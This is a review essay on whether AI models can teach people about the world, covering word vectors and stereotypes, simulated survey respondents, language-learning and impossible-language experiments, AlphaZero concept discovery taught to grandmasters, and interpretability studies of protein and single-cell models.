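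On this view, even a model that only parroted its training text would be useful to science. Alexander von Humboldt wrote that when he travelled along the Orinoco in 1800, people showed him an old parrot that nobody could understand because, they said, it spoke the language of the Atures, a people who had died out. If they were right, the parrot's speech was evidence of how the Atures had spoken, and more accurate copying would have made it better evidence, even though the parrot understood nothing and had nothing new to say.

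In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues used simple language models in this way, studying word vectors learned from American text of different decades of the twentieth century. They measured whether the words for each occupation lay closer to words for women or to words for men, and found that this changed over time with the share of women in those occupations in the census. The vectors also reflected stereotypes, which make them less reliable as evidence about the people described but useful to historians who study stereotypes.

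*From LLM to LDM* (Lakel, 2025) describes the training text as a "structurally faithful encoding" of how a civilisation perceives reality. Lakel is right that documents bear traces of their writers' experience, ways of thinking and social conventions, but "faithful" is too strong, because web text overrepresents some groups and almost entirely leaves out others. Post-training adds further distortion, since a chat assistant's answers also reflect what its raters and developers wanted. A base model trained on a known collection of text is therefore a much better source about culture than a chat assistant.

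### Stand-ins for survey respondents

Some researchers ask models to answer surveys as if they were particular people. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had 105,165 participants in total. In these experiments, researchers show people different messages and then ask them the same questions to measure each message's effect. The effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and could not have been in its training data, so GPT-4 wasn't just remembering the results.

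James Bisbee and colleagues came to a much less favourable conclusion the same year. They had ChatGPT play respondents to a large American election survey and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the individual ratings varied less than those of real people. The researchers then estimated how the ratings depended on traits such as age and party. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from those for real people, and 32% of those that differed had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

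The two studies are compatible, because an average is easier to get right than the differences between people. Suppose half of a population rates the police at 30 and the other half at 70. A model that answers 50 for everyone gets the average right but misses the disagreement. Simulated respondents may therefore help a researcher decide which of 20 messages to test on real people, but they are a poor way to study a divided public. They are least trustworthy for people who write little online, whose views are often the hardest to learn by other means.

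### A stand-in for a child learning language

Noam Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unless they are born knowing which grammars are possible. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models should change how linguists think about this argument. They treat models as learners and study what the models learn, which is a more ambitious use than asking them questions about grammar.

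One test uses sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb must agree with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one when the subject was plural, and did so 79% of the time when it was singular. People choose the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time. In another study that Futrell and Mahowald describe, researchers trained models on text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", although agreeing with the nearest noun would have fitted their training text just as well.

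Many linguists had assumed that a learner can generalise correctly only if it cannot consider most grammars. Large neural networks can represent countless absurd grammars but tend to learn simple ones, a tendency Futrell and Mahowald call a soft bias. One such bias favours languages in which words that predict each other are close together, as "brown" and "box" are in "big brown box".

The models are good evidence that a learner can master agreement without a built-in grammar, but much weaker evidence that children lack one, because children may master it in a different way. Language models also usually need far more words than a child hears. Futrell and Mahowald accept this, but they note that building grammatical structure into networks has so far reduced the gap only a little.

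### Impossible languages

Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. If so, models lack the biases that shape human languages. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others placed the marker for a singular or plural verb exactly four words or tokens after the verb. Linguists commonly hold that no human grammar counts words this way.

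The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models learned English more efficiently than the altered versions, and did worst when the words were in random order.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Fully reversed sentences were usually no harder for it to learn than normal ones. Difficulty also varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions, so altered versions of an easy language were easier to learn than real Russian.

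These results are a serious problem for the claim that GPT-2 shares people's biases, but some of the alterations were rather mild. Reversing a sentence leaves neighbouring words next to each other, so a bias towards keeping related words together wouldn't make the reversed text harder to learn. Another alteration only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence. Ziv and colleagues also used a different way of splitting text into tokens and different training settings. They acknowledge that these differences could have affected the outcome, but argue that a good test shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

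In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics", because they analyse strings of words while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. In another commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that the languages that gave Kallini's models the most trouble were bad examples. One was random, so it had no order to learn. Another used a different shuffle for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. Every learner finds some data hard, they argue, so the important result is that models learn several impossible languages almost as easily as English.

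In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply to Bolhuis and colleagues that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as people learn language from sounds but don't represent only sounds. This is right, and the agreement experiments support it. In response to Bowers and Mitchell, they point out that every altered version of English in the 2024 study was harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that they co-authored that study.

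Their best reply is that people may fail the test too. In a 2003 experiment, German speakers learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because the participants' brain activity differed between the two. These findings are compatible, and together they make ease of learning a poor test of whether a learner is like a human. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) suggests using the altered languages to find out which biases help with learning, and Futrell and Mahowald agree.

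Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues raise the opposite objection. They agree that children learn a lot from statistics, but say that models leave out the interaction in which children use language to get things done. Adults often say "you" to small children, so Polish and Finnish children hear many second-person verbs. A computational model trained on such speech learned the second person well before the first. But the children used the first person earlier and more accurately, presumably because they often wanted to talk about themselves. That model was much simpler than a large language model, but its failure shows what a child could pick up from word frequencies alone, which makes it easier to see what the child's own purposes add.

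## Learning about the world from a model's internals

A model may have learned regularities that never appear in its answers, and people could find them by examining its internals. Looking inside matters most for models that don't write sentences, such as those that predict how cells respond to a drug.

### Microscopes and telescopes

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, was an early advocate of this idea. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described Olah's proposal for a "microscope AI". People would train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of letting the model act. Olah's example was Google Translate. Its users get translations, but a microscope would let them see everything the network had learned about language.

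In an essay that Hubinger quotes, Olah compares a network to a telescope. Looking through a telescope teaches people something about telescopes, but much more about the stars. He adds that a scratch on the lens is easy to see. It may be harder to recognise as a scratch, since an astronomer who sees a dark line across the Moon for the first time has to find out whether the line is on the Moon or on the lens.

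The stochastic parrot dispute is partly about whether people can learn about the world from a language model's internals, or only about text. They can learn about the world if the model has learned the structure of what the text describes, as well as which words go together. The two are hard to separate, because word counts reflect the world, as the circle of months does, but they also reflect legends and mistakes. A model trained on the web may well place Atlantis on the same internal map as Lisbon, at coordinates that reflect where people say Atlantis was.

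Unlike text, measurements such as protein sequences and planetary positions have no writer whose intent a model could miss. The 2021 critique was not about models trained on measurements, but its claim about recombination has a close counterpart for them. A model of cells could learn which measurements tend to occur together without learning anything about what causes them.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

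The best example of people learning something from a model's internals comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play better than any human without training on text or measurements. Chess is a good place to look for new ideas because people have studied it for centuries and can test an idea by playing.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. The researchers recorded the network's internal state after each move of these lines, and looked for a vector v that gives the best line a higher score throughout:

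$$v\cdot z_t^{+}>v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t$$

Here z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's state after move t of the best line, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is its state at the same point in a worse one. Suppose a state had only three numbers, (3, 1, 2) in the best line and (1, 1, 2) in the worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) then gives scores of 3 and 1, and its zeros leave out the two numbers that are the same in both lines. The researchers preferred vectors like this one, with as many zeros as possible, because they wanted each concept to contain nothing irrelevant.

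They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since these probably involve ideas that it learned late in training. This gave them many candidate vectors, which they filtered in two stages:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve its play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
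- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and then from the main patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1%.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter is rather indirect because it compares games only as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters might also know an idea that they seldom get to play.

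The researchers then taught the concepts to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
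| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally count as a loss of three points. White is still better in that line, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

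Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since it had only four participants. They also warn that the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. The answer key was AlphaZero's own moves, so the scores show that the grandmasters came to agree with it more often. That is probably an improvement, but it isn't quite the same as playing better.

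The grandmasters also never saw the vectors. They learned from moves, as chess players have long learned from computers, and the researchers used the internals to choose which moves to show them. In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from the moves and evaluations of Go programs but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside the programs. The chess study goes further, but the researchers admit that it is hard to say what two puzzles based on the same concept have in common, so people can apparently use a concept before anyone can state it.

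### Proteins and genomes

In biology, researchers usually find a model's concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each of the model's internal states as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. They work out what each pattern, called a feature, stands for by looking at which inputs activate it.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites studies that applied this method to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Its features matched established concepts, such as recurring structural patterns and binding sites, where other molecules attach to a protein. Researchers have found similar features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Some of these mark the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out.

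These findings are mostly rediscoveries. They are good evidence that a model trained only to predict sequences can learn biology, and they give biologists a reason to examine the features that don't match anything already known. But an unfamiliar feature could reflect either an undiscovered type of binding site or a bias in which proteins people have chosen to sequence.

### Cells and the genes that control them

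The results for models of single cells are less encouraging. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of cells. Biologists hoped such models would reveal which genes control which others.

However, genes can be active together without one controlling the other. Suppose gene A switches on both B and C. The activity of B and C will then rise and fall together across millions of cells, so a model can use one to predict the other. But if a biologist switches off B, C doesn't change. This pattern is called co-expression, and it is often good enough for a model that only has to fill in missing measurements.

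*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined both models and matched 29% to 59% of their features to known biology. Most of these matches were to genes that are expressed together or belong to the same biological pathway. The study also compared the features with experiments that changed the activity of particular genes. It found a specificity of only 6.2% and concluded that the models contain little information about which genes control which.

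*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports a more positive result for scGPT, an internal structure that follows the development of blood cells. The researchers extracted this structure as a separate algorithm that can compete with existing methods, and they believe they are the first to do this with such a model. Biologists already knew how blood cells develop, so the work gave them a new tool more than a new fact.

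If the models had learned how genes control each other, they should be good at predicting what happens when someone changes a gene's activity. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models on this, including Geneformer and scGPT. In one test, the models had to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. All seven made substantially larger errors than a rule that just adds up the two genes' separate effects, measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if activating one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1 on this scale and activating the other raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5.

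Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that for genes nobody had changed in the training experiments, none of the models they tested consistently beat the average of the known results. Poor predictions alone don't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, as the taxi model's map of Manhattan showed. So the researchers also took the gene vectors out of two models and used them in a simple linear predictor. This predictor beat the average, so the vectors contained something useful, but it didn't consistently do better than when it used vectors calculated from the much smaller training experiments.

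The most accurate method was a linear predictor trained on experiments on a different type of cell. A few thousand interventions were thus more useful for prediction than millions of passive observations, as one would expect if the models had learned which genes are expressed together.

Later tests gave more mixed results but did not overturn the earlier ones. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets and found that their ranking depended on the measure of success. No method consistently generalized to new cell types. *VCBench* (2026) notes that deep learning models can do better on measures that focus on the effects specific to each intervention. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

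### Explaining the model or the world

Posner and colleagues think these failures have a common cause. Interpretability research, they write, "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Scientists look for mechanisms that explain many observations, whereas training rewards a model for its predictions, however it arrives at them. They illustrate the difference with a flagpole. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations are equally accurate, but only the first explains its result.

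A model trained to predict may therefore contain no mechanism to find. Besides the single-cell models, they cite the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. They conclude that people can't extract explanations after training and must design models that organise what they learn into reusable mechanisms from the start.

Better tools for looking inside a model can't find what isn't there, but frequent failure doesn't mean success is impossible. Researchers recovered a complete and correct algorithm from the network that learned addition modulo 113, even though nothing required it to be readable. In the orbit experiments, limiting the information available to the network was enough to make the force readable. This result supports the proposal to change how people train models, but researchers still found the force through ordinary analysis after training.

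A regularity can also be worth knowing before anyone can explain it. In 1609 Kepler published that planets move in ellipses, almost 80 years before Newton explained why, and Newton needed Kepler's result. If a network had learned only the ellipses, from data that nobody had understood, finding them in its internals would still have been a major discovery.

Interpretability directly explains only the model, just as reading any instrument directly shows only the state of that instrument. We can read temperature from a thermometer only because someone has tested how its liquid responds to heat.

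### Testing a hypothesis from inside a model

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out what such testing would involve for neural networks. They accept that the way a model computes its predictions may differ from the process that produced its data. Researchers can therefore draw hypotheses about the world from a mechanism found in a model, but they need evidence from outside the model to establish them.

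Before that, researchers must know what the model is doing. Hu and colleagues recommend asking how much a finding depends on how it was measured, whether it concerns the right kind of object (a neuron, say, or a pattern across many neurons), and whether the model uses the information. They also recommend asking what each part does, how the parts work together, and what stays the same under other conditions. Researchers can ask these questions in any order and return to them later.

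*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests in unusual detail whether Geneformer's internals reveal which genes control others. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, units that pass information from one gene's position to another's. The hypothesis is that strong attention between two genes means that one controls the other. The initial results look promising, as the best five heads scored 0.70 to 0.75 when compared with a database of known control relationships. This score is the probability that a real link ranks above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

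Some findings depended on the choice of score. When Kendiukhov gave scGPT data from 1,000 kidney cells instead of 200, the top-ranked links matched the database less well in all nine runs, but a score based on the whole ranking improved.

Links between genes may be the wrong thing to look at. Biologists turned down genes one at a time in a line of leukaemia cells and recorded which others changed. Attention links predicted these changes with a score of 0.704, about the same as plain correlation between genes, which scored 0.703. How much a gene normally varies from cell to cell scored 0.881, even though this measure ignores which gene the biologists turned down. Some genes change easily whatever happens to the cell. Adding attention links to a prediction that used three simple measures of this kind lowered the score by 0.0004.

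Switching off the 50 attention heads that best matched the database barely changed the score, from 0.704 to 0.701. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But the test may have missed some of the regulatory heads' effects. The starting score of 0.704 was measured from attention in layer 13, and the layers that best matched the database are late ones. If the scores after switching heads off also come from layer 13, heads in later layers could not have affected them, because information only flows forward through the model. That would explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same.

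**Job and organisation.** Even a large drop in accuracy would not have shown what a head does. If a head carries a signal from a controlling gene to the genes it controls, switching it off should change the model's predictions for those genes but not for others. The tests measured overall accuracy, so they can't confirm or refute such a role. Without knowing what each head does, we also can't yet say how the heads work together.

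In retinal cells, attention predicted the changes better than correlation did (0.747 compared with 0.658). Each gene's normal variation predicted them better still (0.866). The advantage of simple facts about single genes therefore held in both types of cell, whereas attention beat correlation only in the retinal cells.

The experiments on real cells also provide the evidence from outside the model that Hu and colleagues ask for. Attention added nothing to the predictions, which counts against reading it as a map of gene control. The experiments don't completely settle the matter, because turning down a gene also affects others indirectly, through intermediate genes. They also concern attention, so knowledge of gene control could still exist in another part of the network.

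By the same standard, the chess study needs a more independent test of AlphaZero's concepts. It used puzzles to test whether grandmasters could learn the concepts, but it also used AlphaZero to mark their answers. A further test could have the grandmasters play out similar positions against strong opponents.

### Whether models converge on reality

Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if agreement between models could replace some of them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the models get better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of interpretability research.

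Huh and colleagues argue that pictures and texts both reflect the same world. Many ways of representing a few pictures work well, but far fewer work for millions of pictures and many tasks. If larger models also tend towards simple solutions, they should end up with similar representations whatever kind of data they are trained on. To test this, they compared which captions language models treat as similar with which of the matching pictures vision models treat as similar. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether that is a lot.

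A rival explanation is that the models agree because their training data have the same biases. People photograph and write about much the same things. A model trained on holiday photographs and another trained on travel writing could both overstate the Eiffel Tower's prominence in Paris, because tourists so often photograph it and write about it.

AlphaZero lets us exclude this explanation in one small domain, chess, because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still predict many human chess concepts from its internal states. The overlap must therefore come from the game itself or from some general tendency of learners. Probes for human concepts can only find human concepts, but a method that didn't look for specific concepts also found patterns that people could interpret.

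Even in chess, the overlap between human and model concepts has limits. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a format that is harder to read. But the result also fits Olah's 2019 guess that models would have increasingly clear human concepts up to about human ability and increasingly alien ones beyond it.

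Different models can also converge on a real pattern without converging on an explanation for it. Geneformer receives genes ranked by activity, scGPT receives the activity values themselves, and the two models differ in size and training. Both still learned mainly co-expression, or which genes tend to be active together. This pattern exists in real cells, but a biologist who took its presence in both models as evidence that one gene controls another would often be wrong.

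Agreement between models is least helpful for finding new ideas, because a concept that every model shares with people is one people already have. Schut and colleagues found new concepts by discarding any that the grandmasters' games could account for. But an idea that only one model has could be either a discovery or a mistake.
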